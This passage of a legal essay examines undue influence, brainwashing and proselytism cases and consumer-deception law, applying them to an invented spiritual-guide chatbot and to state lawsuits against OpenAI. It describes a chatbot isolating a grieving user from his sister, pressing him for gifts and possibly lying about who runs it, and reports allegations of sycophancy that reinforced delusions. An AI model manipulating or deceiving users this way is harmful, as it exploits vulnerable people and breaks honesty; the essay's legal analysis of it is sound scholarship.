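Several signs together may show that the pressure was excessive, though one alone proves little. The court added that the superintendent could have called Odorizzi to his office a day or two later, explained the same options and let him think overnight. Odorizzi would then have had no case, even though the content of the message would have been the same, so the test is largely neutral about content.

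California later wrote a broader definition into its elder-abuse law, section 15610.70 of the Welfare and Institutions Code. According to Lake County News' *Estate planning financial elder abuse and undue influence*, it took effect in 2014, and claimants before then often had to prove abuse of a confidential relationship. The section, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity. Courts must consider four factors: the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's apparent authority, the tactics used and the fairness of the result. Vulnerability includes "emotional distress", which would cover grief. The examples of authority include a "spiritual adviser", and the tactics include affection and control over the victim's contact with others.

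The fairness factor could lead courts back into judging beliefs. Courts may weigh what the victim gave against the value of what the victim received. If the victim paid for messages from a higher being, a judge who values them at nothing has in effect ruled that they were fake. Courts may also consider whether the victim departed from earlier intentions or conduct, but every genuine convert does that. The statute limits this risk by providing that an unfair result alone cannot prove undue influence. Judges could go further and confine this factor to how the gift affected the victim's finances, such as whether the victim can still pay the rent, which they can assess without deciding whether the belief is true.

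### Trust in a chatbot

The man would have to sue the operator, because AI has no legal personality in English law (Chambers and Partners, *Artificial Intelligence 2026*, 2026). But a user may trust the character on the screen and barely know the operator's name. In *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* (2026), Paterson and Bant point out that courts generally apply the doctrine to influence between humans, whereas AI is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans define.

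The difficulty of proving intent matters less here than it did for sincerity, because presumed undue influence doesn't depend on a guilty mind. In *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, reported in Estates Gazette, the recipient of a gift stressed that nobody had accused her of wrongdoing, but she still lost. The court held that it intervenes as a matter of public policy, to keep a relationship of trust from working against the person who placed that trust. A court applying this doctrine would therefore not have to find out what a language model intends.

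The man would still have to prove a relationship of trust. Gordon-Tapiero, in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, describes users who share secrets and vulnerabilities with chatbots and feel less alone. The family-law scholar Clare Huntington, in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, calls AI companionship "a new kind of relationship". But the House of Lords said in *Etridge* that customers don't normally place this kind of trust in their bank, and someone who asks a chatbot for recipes probably doesn't place it in the chatbot either. Three months of nightly talks with a self-described spiritual guide look much more like Dovydenas's daily meetings with Stevens.

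The presumption can apply directly to an operator that receives the gift. The case is harder when a chatbot steers gifts to an independent temple. English courts have dealt with third parties in mortgage disputes such as *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (UK Supreme Court, 2025), in which a man persuaded his emotionally vulnerable partner to exchange her home and savings for a property he was building, and later remortgaged it. Wilberforce Chambers' *Supreme Court hands down judgment in Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank* (2025) explains that a bank with enough warning signs can lose its mortgage unless it took steps to ensure that the borrower understood the deal and had legal advice. A temple that knew how the chatbot was recruiting donors might face a similar duty, but that would stretch a rule made for lenders.

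The seven signs from *Odorizzi* fit chatbots unevenly. A chatbot can insist that a user make a gift tonight, but it can also apply pressure slowly over months, and a user who opens the app at three in the morning has chosen the time and place himself. California's list of tactics suits slow pressure better because it covers affection and control over access to other people.

Evidence might be easier to get than it was in Massachusetts, where the two sides disagreed about which meetings had taken place, because a chatbot's logs can show every message and when it arrived. But the logs don't show what the operator trained the system to do. Smakman (2025), in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*, warns that UK data rights entitle users only to general information about how a company processes their data, not to an account of how the assistant operated in their case.

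### What would count as independent advice

A notice telling users to "consider seeking advice" would do little to help an operator, since what matters is whether the giver could make up his own mind. A second chatbot from the same company would not be independent, just as Dovydenas's new broker was not when he told Stevens, instead of her, what he thought about her investments. A rival company's chatbot would have no stake in the gift, but it might be sycophantic, meaning that it flatters or agrees with users regardless of merit. If the man asked whether his generosity was wise, it might simply praise him.

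The most convincing evidence would be that the man had discussed the gift with someone who stood to gain nothing from it and who knew its size and his finances. An operator could hold large gifts for a week and suggest such a conversation before accepting the money.

Judges disagree about whether advice can rebut the presumption if the giver ignores it. Allen finds some authority that it can and some that it almost never can. The stricter view is hard on believers, who may regard a cautious lawyer as a temptation. It would also let the adviser's opinion of the gift decide the case. Asking whether the giver had a real chance to listen and refuse keeps the judge further from the merits of his faith. But a giver who had that chance may still not have chosen freely, because a chatbot could spend weeks preparing him to dismiss whatever the adviser says.

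### Proposals for fiduciary duties

Some scholars would place continuing fiduciary duties on AI companies. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or trustee, must act in the interests of someone who depends on them. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes designing conversational agents as digital fiduciaries, and *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* argues that such duties are overdue, especially when people use AI for healthcare or therapy. It quotes a court's rule that neither party to a fiduciary relationship may "exert influence or pressure upon the other".

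Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain made a similar proposal for digital platforms more than a decade ago, but it never took hold in law. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks argues that it failed because platforms had no defined purpose, users didn't really delegate anything to them, and trust didn't make users vulnerable. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, which he thinks cultivates a defined purpose, delegation and vulnerability through trust. He would have courts examine the marketing, the design, what the system says about itself and how people rely on it.

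On this view, a chatbot could create a fiduciary duty through what it says, and the company that deployed it would owe that duty. This would help in the invented case if no employee wrote the claim about a higher being. Marks would also stop companies from disclaiming the duty in their terms of service. He thinks courts can begin without new legislation.

Marks accepts that people may not expect from a "doctor bot" what they expect from a doctor. He also places chatbots on a spectrum, from those that companies market for a trusted role to those that users treat as authorities without being invited to. The case for liability is weakest where users supply the authority themselves, because a company can't easily stop a lonely person from trusting a recipe assistant's answers on any subject. Another objection is that most sellers are free to put their own profits first, and loyalty would be expensive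 for a company that earns more the longer people talk to its chatbot. Supporters can answer that this conflict of interest is the reason for the duty.

A duty to serve the user's best interests could also require a judgement about belief. A judge might have to decide whether it is good for the man to spend his evenings in prayer, or to leave his old party for a new one. The narrower parts of a duty of loyalty avoid this. Marks's version would bar self-dealing, kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance. A court can find out whether an operator took a commission on gifts without deciding whether the man's new life is good.

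### Why a changed belief is out of reach

A court can rescind a transaction because money can be returned. Smakman describes a legal analysis by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research body, and the law firm AWO, which included a scenario where an AI companion gradually reinforces an ideology until the user's political views become more intolerant. She reports that UK law provides no clear recourse for influence on opinion. If the user has given nothing away and signed nothing, a court has no transaction to undo, and it cannot order someone to return to their earlier opinions. The scenario also counts the shift as harm partly because the new views are intolerant. A neutral rule would have to treat a shift towards tolerance the same way if the companion had used the same methods.

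There may also be nobody willing to sue, because people who still hold the belief usually don't think that anyone has wronged them. Allcard and Dovydenas went to court only after leaving their churches, and Dovydenas changed her mind with the help of her family and two counsellors before any judge heard her claim. French and Japanese laws on exploiting weakness offer further remedies, but after a court rescinds a gift, the believer can still keep the belief and even give the money again.

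### The invented case under the test of pressure

The man has a good chance of recovering much of the $40,000, because his grief, the nightly talks and the advice to avoid his sister all support his claim. An English court would then ask whether the gifts call for an explanation, which depends on his savings and his past giving. If they do, the company would have to show that he decided freely, and a founder's prayers would not help to show that. In California he would probably rely on the general contract law in *Odorizzi*, because he is 62 and an elder must be at least 65.

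He might not recover everything, because the First Circuit would want evidence for each gift. A donation from the first week, before the chatbot had mentioned his sister, could well stand. He could use the logs to show what the chatbot said before each later payment, a record Dovydenas lacked for her $80,000 in cheques.

An English court might treat the political version differently. If it accepted the spiritual chatbot as a religious adviser, it would presume influence, while the political convert would have to prove that he trusted his chatbot. Judges could remove the difference by requiring both men to prove trust. The religious claimant would then lose the presumption, but he would hardly need it because he could use three months of transcripts to show his trust.

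## Brainwashing claims and improper conversion

A court that finds undue influence can order a gift returned, but it does not address the giver's new beliefs. Some former converts and their families asked US judges to go further and treat the way a group had converted someone as a legal wrong, which they called brainwashing, mind control or coercive persuasion. Greece had already made some attempts at conversion a crime in 1938.

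### An invitation to dinner

In January 1979 two men approached David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, at a San Francisco bus stop. They said they lived in an "international community" of socially conscious people and invited him to dinner. He asked whether they had a religious connection. They said no, but they were recruiting for the Unification Church, led by Sun Myung Moon.

According to the facts set out in the Supreme Court of California's *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), a van took David Molko at night to a rural camp called Boonville. The group that ran the camp filled his days with exercise, lectures and discussions, and a member went with him wherever he walked. When he asked to go back to the city, members told him he was free to leave but urged him to stay. On his twelfth day, someone told him that the group belonged to the Unification Church. He was angry, but he stayed.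 About two months later, after leaders said the church desperately needed money for taxes, he gave it $6,000. He left only after deprogrammers hired by his parents abducted him and worked for three days to break his attachment to the church.

Recruiters met Tracy Leal, a 19-year-old student, while she was changing buses in the same city that June. She asked a camp director whether the group were "Moonies", and he said they were not. She learned the truth 22 days after meeting the recruiters, and she too stayed until deprogrammers abducted her.

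Molko and Leal both sued the church. The lower courts ruled against them without a trial, so the state's highest court had to read the evidence in their favour and decide whether a jury should hear it. For the purposes of the appeal, the church conceded that its members had lied to draw them in, but argued that the lie no longer mattered because both knew the truth before they formally joined. Molko and Leal replied that the church had already brainwashed them by then, so they could no longer act on the truth.

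By six votes to one, the court let them pursue claims for fraud and for intentionally causing emotional distress, and let Molko try to recover the $6,000 as the product of undue influence. It rejected Leal's false imprisonment claim. Nobody had locked her in or threatened her with force. She had stayed because she came to believe her family would be damned if she left, and the court treated threats of divine retribution as protected religious speech, so they could not support the emotional distress claim either.

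### Why the lie was separable from the doctrine

Justice Stanley Mosk's majority opinion rests on the difference between belief, which the US Constitution protects absolutely, and religiously motivated conduct, which the state may regulate for strong reasons. The plaintiffs made this distinction harder to draw by alleging that the church lied because of a doctrine called "Heavenly Deception", which permits lying to give someone the chance to hear Moon's teachings. The church denied holding any such doctrine. Mosk assumed the allegation was true and still thought a court could judge the lies. A jury would not have to decide whether Moon was the Messiah, or whether Molko's former faith was real, since Molko said it had been real. The church could still preach, worship and recruit openly.

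An earlier California case, *Katz* (1977), had reached the opposite result. Parents of adult church members had obtained temporary legal control over them to have them deprogrammed. The members still believed, and the appeals court refused to decide whether faith or coercion had changed their lives. Mosk saw no such problem when former believers were the ones suing.

He also considered other ways to protect recruits, including making brainwashing a crime and requiring missionaries to obtain informed consent. He thought each would burden religion more than fraud lawsuits would. He added that a political group that tricked people into undergoing coercive persuasion would face the same liability.

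One part of this reasoning is weak, because the court couldn't be very sure how dangerous brainwashing is without deciding whether it exists. Mosk declined to decide that, since experts disagreed and a jury could hear them. Yet he justified the burden on the church by the state's compelling interest in protecting people from brainwashing, and wrote that many of those who go through it without consent develop serious psychiatric disorders.

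Justice Carl Anderson, the only dissenter, pointed out that the church had already conceded the lies. The main question left for a jury was therefore whether brainwashing or faith had kept the two in the group, and the *Katz* court had refused to ask that question. Anderson found all the experts' signs of brainwashing, such as separation from family and the suppression of criticism, in respectable religions. For example, monasteries isolate people, and Jesus told his followers to love him more than their parents.

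Anderson also thought the evidence showed two people making decisions. Molko had threatened to hit a member who followed him, and he had told others he doubted that Moon was the Messiah. When he made his gift, he kept back several thousand dollars without telling the church.

Anderson was right that the majority needed the brainwashing theory to connect the lie with the later harm. But he went too far in suggesting that the government might not be able to act against deceptive recruiting at all. Molko and Leal had asked the recruiters who they were and received false answers. A court could compensate them for the 12 and 22 days before they learned the truth, and it wouldn't need any theory of the mind to do so. Such a claim would be small and wouldn't cover the $6,000. Ordinary undue influence seems the better argument for recovering that money. No jury decided the larger question, because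 the US Supreme Court declined to review the ruling and the parties settled.

### The dispute over the science

Margaret Singer, a psychologist who had examined Molko and Leal and supported their claim, also led a task force on persuasion for the American Psychological Association (APA). Its draft, *Report of the APA Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques* (Singer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1986), covered religious cults, psychotherapy cults and commercial self-improvement courses.

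An American Psychological Association board refused to accept the task force's report. In a memo published as *Final Report of the Task Force* (1987), the board wrote that the report lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. One outside reviewer, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, had no sympathy for Moon but considered "brainwashing" a sensationalist word that explained nothing. The other, Jeffrey Fisher, wrote that the field had no good, hard data. He noted that the dependency the task force attributed to cults could also occur in psychotherapy and between some parents and children, and asked who was to say what counts as exploitation.

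In this memo, the board rejected one report and added that it lacked the information to take a position on the issue. Opponents of the theory have nonetheless relied heavily on the memo. ICSA's *Mind Control in New Religious Movements* quotes the website of CESNUR, a research centre on new religions, which overstates the memo by presenting it as a finding that brainwashing theories are themselves unscientific. The APA also joined a group of scholars in opposing the theory before the California court, in Barker, Bettis and colleagues' *Brief Amicus Curiae of the American Psychological Association*, but later withdrew its brief.

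In 1990 a federal judge had to decide whether a defendant could present the theory to jurors. Prosecutors had charged Steven Fishman with mail fraud for obtaining settlement money from shareholder lawsuits by deceit. He pleaded insanity and blamed the Church of Scientology. *US v. Fishman* (1990), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the testimony he wanted to present. Singer would have testified that Fishman was already suggestible and that the church's techniques had worked on him until his whole view of reality was delusional. Richard Ofshe, a social psychologist, would have testified that the church had manipulated Fishman for nearly ten years to serve its own fraud.

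Experts in that court had to rely on theories generally accepted in their field. The judge allowed expert evidence about Fishman's state of mind but excluded the theory of coercive persuasion in religious groups because it lacked general scientific acceptance. Prosecutors had also argued that the classic studies of thought reform, based on American prisoners of war in China, treated extreme force as a requirement, but the judge read them as describing degrees of coercion. Other courts later cited his ruling when excluding similar testimony. Bitter Winter's *The Fall of Brainwashing Theories in the Late Twentieth Century*, written from the critics' side, calls it the beginning of the end for such theories in American courts.

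Some scholars continued to defend the concept of brainwashing. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki had lived in religious communes, where he saw members lose weight, withdraw and become impossible to talk to. According to *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith*, he first thought they were going through the kind of spiritual crisis that Saint Teresa did, but reconsidered after reading the psychiatrist Robert Lifton on thought reform. His explanation changed even though his observations were the same. A jury would also have difficulty telling spiritual crisis from brainwashing, because weight loss and withdrawal are consistent with both.

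Steven Hassan, a former member of the Unification Church, developed the best-known current version. His BITE model sorts a group's methods of control into behaviour, information, thought and emotion. International Policy Digest's *On America's 250th Anniversary, a Debate Over Religious Freedom* (2026), a commentary that leans towards his critics, reports that the FBI has published an overview of the model for law enforcement officers, and that the model helped shape the prosecution of two founders of OneTaste, a wellness company. A judge sentenced them to prison in March 2026 for conspiracy to obtain forced labour, although nobody had alleged physical force. The law professor Alan Dershowitz warned that prosecutors could bring similar charges against many religious groups by changing a few words. In 2020 the US Commission on International Religious Freedom criticised several governments,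 including France's, for relying on discredited theories of brainwashing. France has made psychological subjection an offence.

Hassan's list can help an investigator, who can ask witnesses who controlled their sleep, money and phone calls. The headings for thought and emotion are more problematic, because many religions teach that doubt is a temptation and guilt is good for the soul. Hassan has applied the model to the Latter-day Saints, the Seventh-day Adventists and Donald Trump's movement. That suggests he is not singling out small sects, but a court can't use a checklist that fits so many people to decide which of them are victims. The OneTaste convictions don't prove the model right either. Federal forced-labour law covers threats of psychological and financial harm, so jurors could convict without accepting any theory of mind control.

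### Missionaries and officers in Greece

A Greek law of 1938 banned attempts to undermine another person's religious beliefs through inducements or fraud, or by taking advantage of "inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety". Police had arrested Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness from Crete, more than sixty times. The European Court of Human Rights' *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993) concerned a visit of ten or fifteen minutes he and his wife made in 1986 to Georgia Kyriakaki, the wife of the cantor at a local Orthodox church.

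A Greek appeals court convicted Kokkinakis because he had explained Scripture so skilfully that Kyriakaki, who lacked a good grounding in doctrine, could not answer him. The ruling extended a ban on exploiting weakness to cover winning an argument about theology. Kyriakaki testified that the conversation had not influenced her beliefs.

The European judges found a violation of religious freedom by six votes to three. According to The Independent, they accepted that a state may punish improper proselytism but found that the Greek courts had not established facts showing that it had occurred. *Partly Concurring Opinion of Judge Pettiti* (1993), written by a member of the majority, went further and concluded that the Greek law itself violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

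Kyriakaki also said she would not have let the couple in if they had told her they were Jehovah's Witnesses. Dissenting judges thought the couple had entered on false pretexts. But the couple had kept quiet about their affiliation, whereas Molko's recruiters denied theirs when he asked. The distinction between silence and denial is worth keeping in a law, since few missionaries or canvassers begin with the fact most likely to get them turned away.

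Even a rule about identity can require a court to judge doctrine. In 1989 a Greek court convicted Jehovah's Witnesses for entering homes "in the guise of Christians" who wanted to spread the New Testament. Jehovah's Witnesses consider themselves Christians, so the court could call this a disguise only by deciding that they weren't. A safer rule would cover the organisation's name, owners and funding, which official records can show.

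Three Pentecostal air force officers brought the next major case, *Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998), after Greek courts convicted them of trying to convert lower-ranking airmen and civilians. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the convictions concerning the airmen, reasoning that a subordinate may find it hard to leave a conversation that a superior has started. It found that the convictions concerning civilians violated the officers' religious freedom.

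That reasoning fits an airman named Antoniadis, who said he felt obliged to take part, but it fits Nikolaos Kafkas less well. Kafkas testified that he had approached one of the officers himself and that nobody had pressed him to join their church, but his father blamed the officers' rank and powers of persuasion. The European judges accepted the convictions concerning Kafkas by seven votes to two.

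The civilians included Anastassia Zounara, whose family life had broken down after her husband joined the Pentecostal Church. Officers visited her and told her that the devil possessed her and her children. She developed psychological problems and eventually cut off contact. The judges found no evidence of improper pressure on the civilians.

Zounara's case looks worse than Kafkas's if judged by distress. The outcomes differed because of rank, which a court can check in a personnel file without asking what anyone believes. But under a test based on rank, a court can also punish someone for a conversation that the convert says he wanted, and a woman in Zounara's position gets no protection.

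In *Jehovah's Witnesses of Moscow v. Russia* (2010), the same court directly addressed an accusation of mind control. Russian courts had dissolved the Witnesses' Moscow community and banned its activities, partly on that ground. The European court observed that "mind control" has no generally accepted scientific definition, and that the Russian courts had neither defined it nor named anyone whose freedom of conscience the alleged techniques had violated. Members had testified that they chose their religion freely. The European court found that Russia had violated the Witnesses' rights. Like the German government's unsupported allegations against the Osho movement, the accusation was not tied to any identified conduct.

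### Identity and authority when the speaker is a chatbot

Courts in these cases have accepted claims based on lies about identity or abuse of rank more readily than claims based on a general theory of mind control. The record on identity is less clear, because the court let Molko's fraud claim proceed only in combination with his claim of coercive persuasion. A legislature could separate the two by making an operator liable if its chatbot falsely denies, when a user asks, that a church or political party runs it. To decide such a case, a court would need only the transcript, the company register and the contracts.

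A chatbot may give a false answer because nobody gave it the right one. The legal test should therefore be whether the operator gave the system correct information and tested its replies, not whether the software intended to lie. A duty to volunteer an account of the movement's teachings would be harder to defend. Mosk thought such a duty would burden religion more than liability for fraud would, and an official would have to decide what counts as a fair account of the doctrine.

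A chatbot has no authority of its own, but institutions can require people under their authority to use one. If a company's compulsory work assistant keeps recommending the founder's religion, an employee can't easily stop using it, and a prisoner or a conscript has even less choice. A ban on recruiting through systems that people are required to use would apply equally to religions and political parties. It would not cover most companion chatbots, because people use those voluntarily and may continue out of affection.

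### What recorded conversations can prove

Witnesses in the older cases often disagreed about simple facts. Molko and the church disputed whether a form he signed before leaving for Boonville named the Unification Church. Antoniadis remembered about seven religious discussions with two of the officers, but the Greek trial court counted about twenty with one of them alone. Kafkas said the officers never gave him Pentecostal literature, but the same court found they had. Chatbot logs would settle disputes like these and the one over which meetings Dovydenas had with her church.

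Even a transcript of every conversation would not have settled *Molko*. Justices Mosk and Anderson had the same testimony and agreed that the recruiters had lied. Mosk thought a jury could find that Molko had lost the ability to decide, while Anderson thought Molko had weighed his options. A transcript would have given both justices more to quote, but a record of a user's answers can't show whether he was capable of answering differently.

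Logs preserve what converts said before they changed their minds, which matters because people who leave a group often reinterpret their time in it. These records could help either side. If the user wrote that he had thought the gift over and was happy with it, that would support the company, although someone under strong influence might write the same thing.

Chatbot operators can also test whether a tactic works, which was rarely possible with human recruiters. They can give one group of users a chatbot that discourages contact with relatives and another group a version that doesn't, much as researchers do in experiments on AI persuasion. If the first group gives three times as much money, the tactic probably works. But the result is an average, so it can't show that the tactic changed the mind of anyone in particular. It also doesn't show that the tactic is improper, since a moving sermon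 raises donations too.

### The grieving man's conversion

The chatbot in the invented case presents itself openly as a spiritual guide, so the man has no claim like Molko's on the facts so far. But suppose that in the first week he asked whether a religious movement was behind the service, and the chatbot falsely said no. He could then sue the company for fraud over the gifts he made before he learned the truth, provided he would have stayed away had he known. For later gifts, he would have to argue that the truth came too late to help him, and the court would again face the dispute over brainwashing. His argument would be weaker than Molko's, because he could end each conversation by putting down his phone and nobody followed him around.

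If the chatbot warned him that the higher being would punish him for leaving, a court that followed the Supreme Court of California would treat the warning as protected religious speech. An argument based on authority is also unpromising, because the company does not employ or command him and only believers recognise the rank of a divine messenger. His grief might not change that, because Zounara's troubles counted for little in *Larissis*.

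In the political version, falsely denying that a party runs the service would be the same fraud. A warning that history will crush deserters would raise a question of free speech instead of religious freedom. The company would probably still win on that point, because it cannot carry out the threat.

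## Consumer deception and claims that can be checked

The California court could judge the lie that Molko's recruiters told him without judging their theology. Consumer law applies the same idea to what sellers tell customers. It is easier to use than fraud law because a regulator doesn't have to prove what the seller believed. But the regulator must still show that a claim was misleading, and no US authority may do that by ruling that a higher being doesn't exist.

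### Deception and unfairness in US law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a company's claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, so a seller isn't liable for every far-fetched misreading. It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect people's decisions about the product.

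The commission doesn't have to find a customer who was deceived by the claim. If a seller targets a particular group, the commission considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the words. One of its examples was terminally ill people who hear about a cure. A company that markets a spiritual guide to the bereaved would presumably have to allow for how grief affects the way people understand its promises.

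The test does not depend on intent. A seller who sincerely repeats a false claim has still deceived customers, so when a chatbot makes the claim, a court doesn't have to decide whose belief counts. Sellers also need evidence, because an advertiser who makes a factual claim implies that it has a reasonable basis for it. The FTC can therefore stop a claim that a tea cures asthma by showing that the seller had no good evidence, without proving that the tea doesn't work. This rule only makes sense for claims that evidence could support. If an official could demand a clinical trial showing that God hears prayers, the official could shut down any preacher who charges for a book, because nobody has such a trial.

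Unfairness is a separate ground, and Congress wrote the current test into the statute in 1994. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid themselves and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A practice can meet this test even if every statement the company made was true. International Harvester made tractors whose hot fuel could spurt out of the tank and burn the driver. In 1984 the FTC ruled that the company's silence about this danger was unfair but not deceptive.

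In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC limited what counts as an unfair practice. The injury must usually be lost money or a risk to health or safety, and emotional harm is not ordinarily enough. It also said it would not ban an advertisement merely for offending some viewers' tastes or social beliefs. These limits exclude most disputes about doctrine, but such disputes can still arise when an official weighs a practice's benefits against the injury. If followers say that an expensive course brought them closer to God, the official has to decide how much that benefit is worth, and even deciding that it is worth nothing is a theological judgment. The official can avoid that judgment by weighing the benefits of the sales tactic, such as a countdown clock on the payment page, instead of the benefits of the faith.

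### The European directive and its version of undue influence

The EU's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) bans practices that fall short of professional diligence and materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. It also specifically bans misleading and aggressive practices. A practice can be misleading even when all the information is correct, if its overall presentation is likely to deceive people into a transaction they would not otherwise have made. Hiding information that people need for an informed decision is also misleading.

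Good faith is not a defence in the EU, just as it is not in the United States. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian travel agency that had advertised exclusive access to certain hotels. The hotels had promised exclusivity and then broken their word without telling the agency. The court held that a false statement like this can be misleading even if the trader took all the care one could expect.

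An annex lists practices that are always unfair, including falsely claiming that a product can cure illness and claiming that a product helps people win games of chance. The ban on gambling claims applies whether or not anyone proves them false. A business that sold prayers to Eleggua, the saint in the New York lottery case, as a way to pick winning numbers would break the ban, and a judge could rule on the case without taking a view on the saint. Legislators decided in advance that such claims are unfair, whatever the product or creed.

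A practice is aggressive if it significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. The directive defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, with or without physical force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Among other factors, authorities must consider the timing and persistence of the approach and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the person's judgement.

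Under the doctrine that Allcard relied on, English judges could presume influence from a relationship of trust and make the recipient disprove it. The directive requires pressure and has no such presumption. It also covers only traders and their products, so it would not apply to a gift between relatives. But a public authority can act before anyone has lost money, without waiting for a disillusioned believer to sue. Since a 2019 amendment, member states must also give harmed consumers individual remedies, such as compensation or the right to end the contract.

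The word "credulity" in the directive is risky for believers. If a trader could foresee that a practice would affect people who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or "credulity", authorities judge it from the perspective of that group. Officials can check infirmity and age against a diagnosis or a passport, but an official who calls a guru's followers credulous has usually already decided that the guru is wrong. It would be safer to read "credulity" as inexperience with a kind of product or sales method, which doesn't depend on what people worship.

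### E-meters, cancer supplements and mediums

In 1963 US officials seized more than a hundred E-meters from the Founding Church of Scientology in Washington, D.C. An E-meter measures changes in the skin's electrical resistance, and Scientologists use it in a form of counselling called auditing. The government argued that the church's literature made false medical claims for the device, which would make it a misbranded medical product, and a jury agreed.

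The federal appeals court in Washington overturned that verdict in *Founding Church of Scientology v. United States* (1969). The government had not disputed that Scientology was a religion, and the jurors had received extensive literature that mixed accounts of healing and the spirit. They might have found the device misbranded because they thought a religious doctrine was false, which *Ballard* did not allow. The court left open the possibility of action against nonreligious claims.

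Judge Gerhard Gesell took up that possibility in 1971 and found that much of the literature made false medical and scientific claims with no reference to religion. But he let the church have its E-meters back for use in genuine religious counselling, as long as they carried a prominent notice that the device had no medical or scientific power to improve anyone's health.

The notice is close to neutral because it is confined to medicine and science. The limit to religious counselling is less neutral because an inspector has to decide which sessions are genuinely religious. Some claims also fall on both sides of Gesell's line between the medical and the religious. For example, a church may teach that auditing cures asthma by freeing the spirit.

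In *Daniel Chapter One v. FTC* (2010), the same appeals court gave a fairly firm answer for that mixed kind of claim, at least when the claim is used to sell a product. James and Patricia Feijo ran Daniel Chapter One, which they described as a religious ministry. It sold four dietary supplements with claims that they treated cancer or relieved the side effects of chemotherapy and radiation. The FTC has authority only over businesses that operate for profit. The Feijos said theirs did not, but the commission examined its finances and found that it paid the couple's living expenses.

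The Feijos had no scientific tests of the supplements and relied partly on customers' stories. The commission ruled that claims to treat cancer require competent and reliable scientific evidence, and ordered the Feijos to stop making them. The court upheld the order and rejected their free speech and religious freedom arguments. The question was whether the sellers had proper evidence for their claims about the supplements, so nobody had to decide whether God heals. A secular supplement firm would have faced the same question. This reasoning doesn't cover a preacher who tells a congregation that prayer cures cancer but sells nothing.

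Britain used to have a special law for mediums, the Fraudulent Mediums Act 1951. It made it a crime to pose as a medium for payment with intent to deceive, or to use a fraudulent device, and it exempted entertainment. A sincere medium therefore did not break the law. In 2008 the government repealed the act, leaving mediums subject to the general consumer regulations that implemented the EU directive. Parliament has since replaced those regulations with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024.

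Some spiritualists protested in 2008 when general consumer rules replaced the old law on mediums, and their objection had some merit. Under the old law, prosecutors could convict a medium who was pretending, without asking whether the dead speak. The general rules dropped intent, which makes it easier to act against a false claim about a price or a cure. But when a medium claims to speak to someone's late wife and sincerity is irrelevant, a court can only ask whether the claim is true. Courts can avoid that question by confining cases to what a medium did or promised in checkable terms, such as secretly researching a client on social media before "receiving" the details. Some mediums tried to protect themselves by labelling their sessions as entertainment, which must offend people who regard a séance as worship.

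### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under their states' consumer protection laws. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately but used the same lawyers, and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They also dispute its description of ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable.

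Some of the alleged misrepresentations are easier for a court to check than others. In *A view from DC*, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan uses Arizona's complaint as a guide to the other states' complaints. Arizona accuses OpenAI of false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app store ratings. A court can compare a statement about human oversight with staffing records. A claim that a product is "safe" is harder to check, because sellers are allowed to use vague praise and no product is safe for everyone. The states also say OpenAI broke a promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research. That may be simple to prove, but the states would still have to show that the promise mattered to people choosing a chatbot.

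The states allege that OpenAI used sycophancy to manipulate ChatGPT's users. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing their delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping them plan violence. Arizona alleges deception by omission, saying OpenAI hid that it used sycophancy and humanlike behaviour to make users dependent. A separate count is for unfair design, on the grounds that the product is dangerous and addictive and OpenAI tested it too little.

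The Florida Attorney General's Office had made a similar case in June in its *Complaint* (2026) against several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. According to a news report on ArcaMax, Florida defines sycophancy as affirming users' beliefs instead of challenging them. It alleges that the motive is financial, because longer conversations produce more data and make people more likely to buy a subscription. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* describes some of the evidence. OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that its GPT-4o model had leaned towards overly supportive answers, and a newspaper's analysis of 47,000 conversations found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no".

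OpenAI's acknowledgement is better evidence than a high rate of "yes" answers, which could simply mean that people ask a lot of questions like "Can I freeze this soup?" To prove sycophancy, the states would have to show that the chatbot agreed with users when a candid answer would have been different. The acknowledgement could also help OpenAI defend itself against the charge that it hid the problem, at least for people who signed up after April 2025 and might have heard about it.

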